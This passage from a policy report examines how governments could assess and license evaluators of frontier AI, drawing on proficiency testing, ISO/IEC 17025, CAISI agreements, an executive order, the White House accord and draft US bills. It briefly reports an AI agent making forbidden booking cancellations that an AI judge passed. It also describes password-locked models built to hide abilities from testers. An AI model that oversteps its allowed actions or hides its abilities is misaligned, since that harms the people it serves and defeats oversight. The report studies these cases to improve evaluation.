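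Evaluators can also be consistent but wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) scored 2,160 customer-service conversations in several ways. An AI judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's built-in scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. Human annotators found 11 cases in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's policy. The judge passed at least ten of them.

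A simple rule caught all 11, but it used the answer key to tell whether each task called for a change. When Im gave the policy document to a stronger judge, the judge also caught all 11 but marked most of the correct conversations as failures. An applicant's repeatability is therefore weak evidence of its competence.

### Six kinds of proof

An applicant can offer several kinds of evidence of its competence, which differ in what they show and how easily the applicant can game them.

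| Proof | What it shows | How an applicant can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Its staff have studied or worked in the field | List famous advisers who will not do the work |
| Published work | Its authors can design a test and explain it | Publish only the successes, or rely on authors who have left |
| Past evaluations | Someone trusted it with real work | Claim credit for a project that others ran |
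| Review of methods | Its procedures are sound on paper | Copy good guidance into a manual that nobody follows |
| Supervised trial | Its staff can do the work while an assessor watches | Send its best people and rehearse on similar tasks |
| Proficiency test | It gets close to a reference result on a set problem | Obtain the tasks in advance, or make far more effort than usual |

Credentials such as a doctorate in virology or a record of finding software flaws are most useful as evidence that an evaluator understands the hazard. They are weak evidence of skill at elicitation, which is newer and taught in few degrees. Published work is better evidence of that skill, but outsiders can rarely check it in detail. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the public results they examined omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

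When an applicant cites past evaluations as proof of its ability, as H.R. 9363's wording seems to invite, an official needs to ask what the applicant did in them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the documented roles of all ten member institutes in the three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new fraud tasks and tools for the third exercise, translated test data and contributed to the cyber analysis, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues note that this does not settle whether Kenya's institute could have repeated the evaluation alone. Still, "took part in an international testing exercise" could describe very different kinds of experience.

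A review of methods is much harder to fake when the assessor reads logs as well as manuals. The three institutes used logs and code to find the cause of Singapore's low score in 2024. NAAIMES recommends keeping full records of inputs, outputs and grading decisions, along with the model version and settings, so a well-run evaluator should already have them. An official could ask for the complete records of one evaluation that found a danger and one that did not. The second set would reveal more because it would show whether the team checked for broken tools and refusals before concluding that the model lacked the ability. Confidentiality agreements with developers may prevent some applicants from sharing such records. The obvious substitute for them is a supervised trial on an open model.

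In a supervised trial, an assessor can also check things that no score captures, such as how staff handle dangerous output, whether they notice a fault in the test environment, and whether they can defend their conclusions when questioned. But these trials take a lot of expert time, and the assessor has to be at least as competent as the applicant.

### What ISO/IEC 17025 would add

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, combines several of these proofs. A laboratory must define the competence each job requires and authorise particular people to do it. It must confirm that it can perform an established method before using it, and validate any method it invents or changes. It must also estimate the uncertainty of its results, keep records that would let someone repeat the work, and correct faulty work, recalling results if necessary. Its equipment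 must be calibrated so that measurements trace back to a recognised reference. The standard also requires impartiality and confidentiality, and calls for laboratories to compare their results with those of others, through proficiency tests or similar exercises, where available.

Much of this would carry over to AI with little change. An evaluator could authorise its staff separately for each hazard. If an evaluator discovered after publication that a test machine was broken, the rule on faulty work would oblige it to reconsider its result and tell the client. The record-keeping requirements fit well with what NAAIMES already recommends.

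Traceability is harder. A laboratory can trace its scales to the kilogram, but hacking ability has no such unit. The model under test may also change without notice. NAAIMES warns that commercial providers can serve the same model with different capabilities, for example by limiting how much text it can take in or storing its numbers less precisely. It suggests checking for this by comparing early results with the developer's published scores. This is a useful check on the set-up, but it makes the developer's own figures the closest thing to a calibration standard.

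An evaluator can calculate how far chance might move its score, but not how much of the model's ability its elicitation missed. A result of "27%, plus or minus 5 points" may seem to rule out 40%, but the margin covers only the variation expected if the same team repeated the same test.

The biggest difficulty is that AI tests go out of date quickly. Validating a laboratory method can take months, which is worthwhile because the laboratory then uses the method for years. In AI, a set of tasks can go from impossible to largely solved in about a year, as the UK institute's expert-level hacking tasks did. Accrediting an evaluator for a fixed list of tests would therefore make little sense. Accreditation bodies in other fields sometimes grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory add or change methods within a defined area if it validates them by an approved procedure. If AI evaluators were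 accredited this way, the assessor would check how an evaluator builds and retires its tests, and would sample a few of them.

Proficiency tests also need some adaptation. When a laboratory measures lead in water, a result that is too high is as wrong as one that is too low. But in a test of dangerous capabilities, an applicant that scores higher than the reference team has found something the team missed, unless the score comes from cheating or leaked tasks. The organiser should check for both, but should not otherwise fail an applicant for scoring higher.

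The reference value may be wrong, as the empty Pythia answers show. An organiser could avoid this problem by training a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The organiser would then know how well the model can perform, and could measure how much of that performance each applicant draws out. However, a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to find than one that is hidden naturally.

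### A worked example: 40% against 27%

Suppose a reference team gets a model to complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and an applicant testing the same model gets 27%. How much a government can infer about the applicant from this gap depends mainly on the number of tasks. If the team tries each of *n* tasks once, the 95% margin of error on a score of 40% is roughly 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / *n*). With 50 tasks, the margin is about 14 points either way, so the applicant's score is within it. With 400 tasks, the margin is about 5 points, and the applicant's score is well outside it.

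The applicant's score is also uncertain, so the margin of error on the gap between the two teams is wider, at about 18 points with 50 tasks and 6.5 points with 400. A 13-point gap is still weak evidence of a real difference with 50 tasks and strong evidence with 400.

A small test is therefore lenient towards weak applicants if officials treat "no proven difference" as a pass. Officials could instead set the much harder requirement that the applicant show it is within, say, 10 percentage points of the reference team. Even if both teams scored 40%, it would take about 185 tasks to show that the true gap was no more than 10 points, and about 740 to show that it was no more than 5.

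Organisers of proficiency tests in other fields commonly use a score called *z*. It is the laboratory's result minus the reference value, divided by a spread the organiser considers acceptable. A *z* beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 is a failure. With an acceptable spread of 5 points, the applicant in the example gets −2.6, a warning, but with a spread of 4 points it gets −3.25 and fails. Nobody has yet established a reasonable spread for frontier AI. It may be quite wide, since competent institutes differed by nine points on a reading test in the 2024 exercise.

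An organiser can learn more from 50 tasks by comparing the teams' results on each task than by comparing only their total scores. Suppose the reference team completes 20 tasks and the applicant completes 13. If the reference team also completes all 13 of the applicant's tasks, it does better on all seven tasks where the results differ, and chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 2% of the time. But the same totals could also arise if the reference team alone completes 12 tasks and the applicant alone completes 5, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time.

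Repeated attempts also help. Eight attempts at each of 50 tasks make 400 attempts, which may be enough to compare the two teams on those tasks. They would not show how the applicant would do on different tasks, so an organiser with a narrow set could approve a team that is good at only one kind of attack.

All of this makes a convincing test of evaluators expensive. The UK institute's simulated attack on a corporate network allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At that limit, 400 attempts would use 40 billion tokens and cost $200,000 per team, assuming a price of $5 per million tokens. The tasks could well cost more than the computing, because experts have to write and check them, the organiser has to keep them secret, and they lose their value once applicants have seen them or models can solve them all. In biology, where a specialist may have to mark each answer, 400 tasks are probably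 impractical.

Testing applicants in groups saves money because some of the cost is fixed. Once an organiser has written the tasks and run the reference team, it can put ten applicants through the same round for little more than the cost of their attempts. It would need a separate round for each hazard, and new rounds as models become too capable for the existing tasks. A 50-task test would still be useful for screening, because it is large enough to distinguish an applicant that scores 5% from a reference team that scores 40%. For an applicant that scores 27%, the cheaper next step is to read the logs and find out why it succeeded less often than the reference team.

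## How do governments choose partners when no licence exists?

The United States does not license evaluators of frontier AI. Federal officials agree with developers on which models to test, and they help choose which organisations get early access to a powerful model. They mostly let developers choose the outside evaluators. The British government tests models itself and hires outsiders to help, so its officials must judge those outsiders' work.

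### CAISI's agreements with developers

The American institute, now CAISI, signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. It signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

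The centre negotiates each agreement with the developer. The announcements describe no application process or criteria, which matters little for developers because only a few well-known companies build frontier models. Under the agreement, the developer provides a model for the centre to test before release, and the centre can test it again afterwards. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers "may" supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which leaves that decision to them.

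Most of the known testers work for governments. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its members came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The energy department brought in its national laboratories, so a nuclear weapons specialist could contribute to a test without moving to NIST. The UK institute also took part in the 2024 joint tests.

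OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* defends this reliance on government, arguing that no private company can match the federal government's access to classified intelligence, its expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear defence, or its secure computers. OpenAI wants a federal framework and is not a neutral judge of who should run one, but its argument is sound for tests that depend on secret knowledge of an adversary's methods. The argument is weaker for elicitation, where private evaluators may have as much practice as officials.

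Private organisations have a smaller and less visible role in CAISI's work. NIST's agreement with the non-profit OpenMined is a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard arrangement under which a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but no money, so an evaluator has to fund its share of the work some other way. The law behind these agreements sets public criteria for selecting partners, but none that measure competence. A laboratory director must give special consideration to small businesses and to consortia that include them, and must prefer businesses located in the United States.

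### Executive Order 14409 and its trusted partners

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that created a second channel for government testing, led by the security agencies. An earlier draft would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*, Trump rejected that draft on 21 May because it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the four-step process voluntary and rules out reading it as a licensing requirement for new models.

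1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
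3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those trusted partners, who get early access to the model.

The 30 days, often described as a review before release, end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order does not specify how long the partners have access before the public.

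Trusted partners are also not meant to be evaluators. The order gives them early access to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A trusted partner might therefore be a bank or power company that uses the model to find security flaws in its own systems before attackers can. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get better access to defensive tools. But Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that the order does not define "trusted partners", so officials and a developer could presumably agree to include an outside evaluator, though nothing requires them to consider one.

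The threshold covers only cyber abilities. A model with weak cyber abilities that could guide someone through making a pathogen would fall outside the order, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The order gives CAISI no named role and only requires the lead agencies to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST. Five developers therefore have agreements with CAISI while another part of the government runs a separate process for some of the same models. The detailed framework, which the agencies had 60 days to design, may set out how the two processes relate.

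### A framework that nobody outside can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary AI testing framework. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date on which companies would start using the framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at a White House meeting on the framework that week, and smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy.

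The text was still private on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups wrote to Trump asking for its release. The signatories ranged from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found that the trusted-partner title still had no established criteria. The public therefore knows only that developers and officials select the partners together.

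There are good reasons to keep part of the framework secret. If the agencies published their hacking tasks, developers could train models on them, and the scores would no longer be a reliable measure of hacking ability. A published threshold would let a developer aim just below it, and might reveal to a hostile government what American officials consider dangerous. The letter to Trump accepts that confidentiality or national security may justify withholding parts of the framework.

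That argument does not extend to the criteria for choosing partners. Suppose the government required a trusted partner to operate critical infrastructure, keep the model on secured computers and report the flaws it finds. Publishing those conditions would reveal nothing about the tests. It would help a regional hospital group decide whether to apply, and would make it harder for a developer to reserve early access for its best customers.

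Because the threshold is secret, companies building models with significant cyber abilities will have to ask the government whether the order covers them, as Latham & Watkins note. This is easy for a company whose staff already meet officials regularly, but a start-up without such contacts may not know whom to ask, or may worry about what happens to its secrets once it has asked.

The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are non-profit organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that work for the government under long-term agreements restricting their outside work.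 They don't depend on AI developers for money, and they already have secure buildings. The agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

The research centres would be more independent of the developers than most private evaluators are, but less independent of the government, since the department that includes the NSA also pays for much of their work. They could probably find a flawed task or a miscalculated score. It is less clear whether they would tell their main customer that the threshold itself was wrong.

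### The White House Accord and its unnamed auditor

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives outside evaluators a clearer role than any other American arrangement. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (the White House now lists SpaceX in xAI's place). The American Presidency Project, an archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara, holds the text.

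*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the two-page document asks companies to set up. The document originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out these deadlines. The table combines the two accounts.

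| Layer | Its job | Deadline agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour in training and use, and stop them from accessing other systems in unintended ways | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
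| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. The auditor could use that month to comment on the draft standards, but it would then be assessing controls it had helped to design.

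The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are working. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An accountancy firm could check controls, such as whether someone reads the alerts and whether bad news reaches the board. Finding out whether the model itself is dangerous requires an evaluator's skills, including elicitation and knowledge of the hazard. A company could hire a firm that is good at one of these jobs and describe it as doing the other.

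The accord sets no qualifications for either job. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complained that the accord calls for independent assessments without specifying who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so a rule requiring accredited assessors would bring it business. *Fortune*, which published the article, disclosed this.

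Desai's interest is a reason to be more careful with the remedy, but not to doubt the gap, since anyone can check the accord's two pages for a definition. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent review of assessors' work and, "where appropriate", accreditation. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals bring different expertise and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system, and warns that expensive assessments could exclude smaller developers. Both points are fair, but accreditation for checking a company's controls would not show that a firm could bring out a model's hacking ability.

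Another criticism is that the developer picks its own auditor and, presumably, pays it. Companies listed on American stock exchanges also choose their financial auditors, but only from firms registered with a public oversight board, which inspects their work. The accord has no register and no inspector. Its board committee could partly make up for this if it controlled the hiring, but its stated role is to oversee the auditors and receive their reports.

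Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the accord. Trump called it morally binding and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Trump justified leaving the work to the companies by saying that the models are so complex that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". If few outsiders can do the work, a strict rule on qualifications might leave some developers with nobody to hire. But the shortage also makes it more likely that a developer will hire an incompetent examiner, perhaps without realising it.

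Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answered critics by calling the accord "a start". Its text allows for the measures to become law later. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, as Duball reports. Liability would give companies a reason to hire strict auditors if they expected to pay for the harm their models caused.

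The accord, which promises auditors, and CAISI's agreements, which provide for government testing, cover different sets of companies. Microsoft agreed to government testing in May but is not one of the accord's six signatories. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five developers with announced CAISI agreements in May.

### How the UK institute brings in outsiders

The UK government is better placed than most to choose evaluators, because UK AISI's own staff test frontier models and can recognise good work. Like CAISI, the institute depends on developers to give it access voluntarily. The government has published its 2025 memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but they are short, general and not legally binding, and they don't specify which models the institute will see or when.

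Some outside help comes by contract. The institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, announced partnerships in 2023 with the security firm Trail of Bits and with ARC Evals, an evaluation non-profit now called METR. Under British procurement law, public bodies must generally advertise larger contracts, publish the criteria for choosing a winner and explain to losing bidders how they scored, which can help them improve their next bid. But the law has national security exemptions, which are likely to matter most for sensitive tests.

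Grants reach more organisations but involve less trust. In 2024 the institute opened a £4 million round for research on the wider risks of AI, with up to £200,000 per project. In 2025 it launched the £15 million Alignment Project with several partners, including the Canadian institute and Anthropic. Reviewers judge these applications mainly on the quality of the proposed research. Winning a grant is therefore useful evidence that a university group is competent, but it does not show that the group can safely handle an unreleased model.

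In late 2024 the institute also offered bounties, inviting outsiders to propose new tests of dangerous abilities in AI agents and paying for those it accepted. A bounty avoids much of the difficulty of assessing applicants, because the institute can judge the test itself. A graduate student with no reputation can compete with a large company, and the institute loses only the time it spends rejecting weak submissions. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, works in a similar way. Outsiders contribute tests to a public collection, and anyone can run them. Neither route gives contributors access to secret models, so neither helps the institute much in finding people to test them.

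In all these arrangements, the institute sets the questions and decides what counts as good work. That probably keeps the quality of the work up, but it makes outside evaluators less of a check on the institute. If the institute's staff all overlooked the same hazard, a contractor working to their specification might overlook it too. A contractor that noticed the omission would have to criticise a customer it hoped to work for again in order to report it.

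### Security clearance is a separate condition

Some of this work requires a security clearance, which is a government's decision that it can trust someone with classified information. American officials make that decision using 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, debts, drug use and past mishandling of information, but not how good the person is at the job.

To get a security clearance, a person needs an employer to sponsor the application and must need access for particular work. To hold classified material, the organisation also needs its own clearance, which requires a sponsor, such as a federal agency, and an investigation of any foreign ownership. The United States generally clears only citizens, although other people can occasionally get limited access. Britain also relies on sponsors, and it usually expects applicants to have lived there for about five years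 for Security Check and about ten for the higher level, Developed Vetting.

An evaluator needs classified work to justify a clearance, but agencies prefer to give classified work to evaluators that are already cleared. Established defence contractors already have both the clearances and the work, as do the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors. A new AI evaluation group usually lacks them, and may employ foreign researchers who cannot be cleared.

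Executive Order 14409 makes the condition more important because its benchmarking process is classified. An evaluator without clearance cannot see the tasks or check the threshold, however skilled it is. Even an evaluator with clearance needs an official to decide that it has a reason to see the classified material.

Agencies can avoid part of the problem by dividing the work. Uncleared specialists can write tasks and develop elicitation methods on public models, and cleared staff can then run them on the secret system. But the specialists would not be able to read the transcripts, and reading transcripts is how the institutes found the cause of Singapore's low score in 2024. Cleared staff with little experience of language models could easily mistake a faulty test for a reassuring result.

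A security clearance can mislead officials if they treat it as a sign of general fitness to evaluate models. Clearances take months to get and look impressive in a bid, but an engineer with the highest clearance who has never tested a language model may still use poor prompts and too small a token budget.

Much frontier testing needs no security clearance. An unreleased model is a commercial secret, which a developer can protect with a contract and secure computers. CAISI also leads unclassified tests of the same broad hazards. Requiring clearances for all evaluation work would exclude many capable people without making the unclassified work much safer.

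### Speed now, and who benefits later

The main advantage of informal arrangements is speed. CAISI signed with three more developers in May 2026 without waiting for Congress. Its director, Chris Fall, said the agreements would help it "scale our work in the public interest", according to MeriTalk. A licensing system would need a law, then detailed rules, then time to examine applicants.

Informal arrangements are also easy to change. CAISI could renegotiate its 2024 agreements when priorities shifted, whereas a legislature would have had to amend a statute. Detailed qualifications for auditors would become outdated as quickly as the tests do, which is probably the best argument against rushing to set them.

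Governments can learn from these arrangements only if someone records at least who tested each model, what the tester examined, and whether later events contradicted the result. Because the framework is private and audit reports don't have to be published, most of this information will stay with the companies and officials involved. The accord's signatories could change this without a new law by naming their auditors, explaining why they chose them, and publishing the scope of the work.

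The signatory companies had four weeks from the December meeting to hire an auditor. With so little time, a company will probably choose a firm it already knows, one that has a confidentiality agreement in place and staff who have used its systems. A small non-profit with excellent published tests has no public process for applying for the work. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories of the September letter worry that a framework shared only with the largest AI companies will entrench those companies' models. Established evaluators could become entrenched in much the same way.

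The effect could outlast the informal period. If Congress passed H.R. 9363 or a similar bill, officials would look for a "demonstrated ability" to evaluate advanced systems. A firm hired in December 2026 could cite its work inside a frontier developer, while an equally skilled group that had not been hired could cite only its tests of public models.

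## How would a licence or accreditation for evaluators work?

Under the White House accord, a developer can hire anyone it likes as its external auditor. Section 112 of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would instead require large frontier developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), an auditor licensed by CAISI's director. The requirement would apply to developers that, counting their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The IVO would check that the developer obeys the law and follows its own published safety framework, and would judge whether that framework is good enough.

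The idea comes from an organisation called Fathom. One of its members writes in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner) that Fathom developed it a decade ago. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the sponsors preferred it to testing by a federal regulator because private organisations are "inherently more agile" and can use the same kinds of technology as the developers they audit.

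### From application to signed report

Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, an applicant for a licence must submit a plan setting out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use to judge a developer's safety measures and verify the developer's compliance. The plan must also explain how the applicant would prescribe fixes, check that the developer had made them, and keep its own methods up to date as models change.

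The director must then find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models it audits reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plan must be adequate for each of the ways the draft says a model could do this: by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

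Expert panels on particular risks would advise the director on granting and revoking licences. They could supply knowledge that CAISI's small staff lacks, but people who know enough to judge a plan for testing biological risks may well work for a developer or a rival applicant. The draft leaves the director to decide, by regulation, how to form the panels.

Unlike evaluators under voluntary agreements, a licensed IVO has a legal right to timely access, on request, to the developer's unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer can impose security rules and limits on access if it tailors them narrowly to protect its secrets, and the IVO must describe any material limitation in its report. The draft doesn't specify whether "systems" includes a version of the model with its safeguards off. An IVO would have a good argument that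 it needs one, but the developer could respond that withholding it is a permitted limit.

Audits take place every six months. The IVO reports to the director on what it examined, what it could not examine, the weaknesses it found and the fixes it recommends. Its lead partner signs the report and certifies that it is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest. If the IVO determines that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to tell the director. The reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and the draft doesn't require anyone to publish them.

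### The licence judges a plan

The draft does not require an applicant to name its staff, submit a past evaluation or test a model while an assessor watches. A firm could therefore submit a sound plan without having anyone who can carry it out. The only explicit statement about the IVO's competence comes from the IVO itself, when its partner certifies that it was qualified.

The FRONTIER Act, the narrower bill that the two sponsors introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would also require applicants to describe the technical qualifications of their staff and subcontractors. This would reveal if a firm had no biologist, but the bill still requires no practical test.

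There is a reasonable case for judging plans, because a licence that depended on past work would shut out newcomers. The draft also lets the director add to the required findings, so a director who wanted proof could require applicants to test an open model under supervision.

The draft also gives the director ways to build a record after licensing. The director can order an extra audit to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. If a different IVO carried it out, the director could compare two auditors' work on the same model, which comes close to a proficiency test. The Cato Institute notes that the draft also funds government experts who could validate audit results. But the director doesn't have to use these powers, and the first audits would have no earlier results to be compared with.

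It is also unclear how much testing an IVO would have to do. Its main task is to assess the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and "mitigation of detected risks". It could do much of this by reading documents and interviewing staff. But an auditor who only checked how the developer handled detected risks would miss any dangerous ability that the developer's own testers had failed to bring out. The plan has to include benchmarks, so the sponsors presumably expect some testing. The amount would depend on the director's minimum requirements for audits.

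### What "acceptable" means

The draft defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model's anticipated benefits are worth $50 billion and it has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. On a simple calculation, the expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. An auditor who put the chance at 6% would get an expected loss of $60 billion and fail it. No existing test can distinguish a 1% chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 6% chance. Testing models also doesn't teach an auditor to forecast their economic benefits, and a developer would have a strong incentive to supply a generous forecast.

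The word "ensure" causes a different problem. An auditor can find a weakness and recommend a fix, but only the developer can make the model safer, so no auditor's plan could literally ensure that a model reaches any level of safety. A director would have to read the phrase more loosely, perhaps as requiring a plan good enough to detect inadequate mitigation.

Unlike a laboratory's accreditation, the licence also can't be limited in scope. An IVO's plan must cover every kind of catastrophic risk, so a group with the best biological tests in the country would fail without an adequate plan for cyberattacks. The FRONTIER Act drops the words "for each category" and lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining fully responsible for the result. This makes the breadth requirement easier to meet, but the specialists still couldn't get a licence for their own field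 alone.

### Could anyone qualify within a year?

Supporters of outside audits admit that the methods are immature. Fathom concedes in the Washington Examiner that a few independent labs are "chipping away" at the problem and that the science is nowhere near what serious oversight needs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also says that the risk evaluations and third-party audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on methods that do not yet exist.

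A director who took the required findings literally would therefore probably have to reject every applicant. A more lenient director could read "adequate" as "as good as anyone can currently do" and license the best few. That seems more likely, because companies would face fines if they had no licensed evaluator to hire. But the licence would then imply much more than the director had found.

The timetable is tight even for a lenient director. Developers must hire a licensed IVO within a year of enactment, but the Commerce Secretary could take about five months to appoint the centre's director, who writes the licensing rules. The director must then publish a proposal, take comments and normally wait 30 days after publishing the final rules before they take effect. The table shows the timetable if the Secretary uses all the time allowed and each stage of rule-writing takes 45 days, which would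 be fast.

| Days after enactment | Step |
|---|---|
| 60 | The Secretary establishes the centre |
| About 150 | The Secretary appoints the director |
| 195 | The director publishes proposed rules |
| 240 | The comment period ends |
| 285 | The director publishes final rules |
| 315 | The rules take effect |
| 365 | Large developers must have hired a licensed IVO |

That leaves 50 days for applicants to finish their plans, panels to advise, the director to decide and developers to negotiate contracts. The Secretary could save several months by appointing CAISI's current head at once, and staff could start drafting rules before the bill passed. Even so, the first applicants would have to write plans to a standard nobody had used before.

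The draft makes no exception for a developer that can't find a licensed IVO. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a year without an auditor could cost a company up to $365 million. The Attorney General could decide not to sue, and a court might be unwilling to punish a company for failing to hire a licensed IVO when none existed. But state attorneys general who opt in to the system could also sue, and a company's lawyers wouldn't want to rely on all of them choosing not to.

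The FRONTIER Act would not require developers to hire an IVO before one is available. It gives officials 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the duty to hire begins a year after they first license an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement". If licensing took three months once the rules were ready, developers would have about 21 months from enactment to hire one. If officials never licensed any, the duty would never begin. If no auditor qualifies, the June draft leaves developers to bear the consequences, whereas the July bill leaves the public without the assessments.

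Another oddity of the trigger is that one small IVO with room for a single client would start the one-year period for every developer the rule covers. The other developers would then depend on more firms qualifying within that year. Congress would at least learn of a shortage, because the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, their independence and any barriers to entry.

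Potential applicants have reason to hesitate because Section 112 of the draft expires three years after enactment unless Congress renews it. Since audits start after one year, a firm that hired virologists and built secure computers could count on only about two years of mandatory audits.

### Losing the licence

Under the draft, the director would have to revoke a licence after finding certain problems with the IVO's conduct, such as a misleading plan, a serious departure from the plan, or a change that compromises the IVO's independence. The director would also have to revoke it for events outside the IVO's control, such as technology making its methods obsolete or models it verified that "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" acceptable mitigation.

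AI tests become outdated quickly, so an IVO could lose its licence either for following an outdated plan or for departing from it. The draft requires each plan to explain how the IVO would update its methods, which should resolve most of the conflict. But it sets no procedure for approving an amended plan, so the regulations would have to provide one.

The rule on unsafe models holds an IVO accountable for its results, which is attractive when nobody can check its skill in advance. But the rule also gives the IVO a motive not to report dangers it finds later. If it discovers that a model it approved is dangerous, it has to tell the director within seven days, and that report becomes evidence for revoking its own licence.

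The FRONTIER Act partly fixes this. An IVO keeps its licence if it identified the weakness in a report, recommended adequate fixes, and can show that the model stayed unsafe because the developer didn't make them. The exception does not help an auditor whose methods missed something the first time, even though officials would most want auditors to admit mistakes of that kind.

Revocation matters more because both texts protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they have audited. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that met its obligations and followed the official rules could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct. Few small firms would accept the work without some protection, because they could hardly insure themselves against losses of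 a billion dollars or more. But the protection leaves a careless IVO with little to lose except its reputation and its licence. If only two IVOs exist, officials may be reluctant to revoke one's licence and leave its clients without an auditor.

### Who evaluates under the other federal bills

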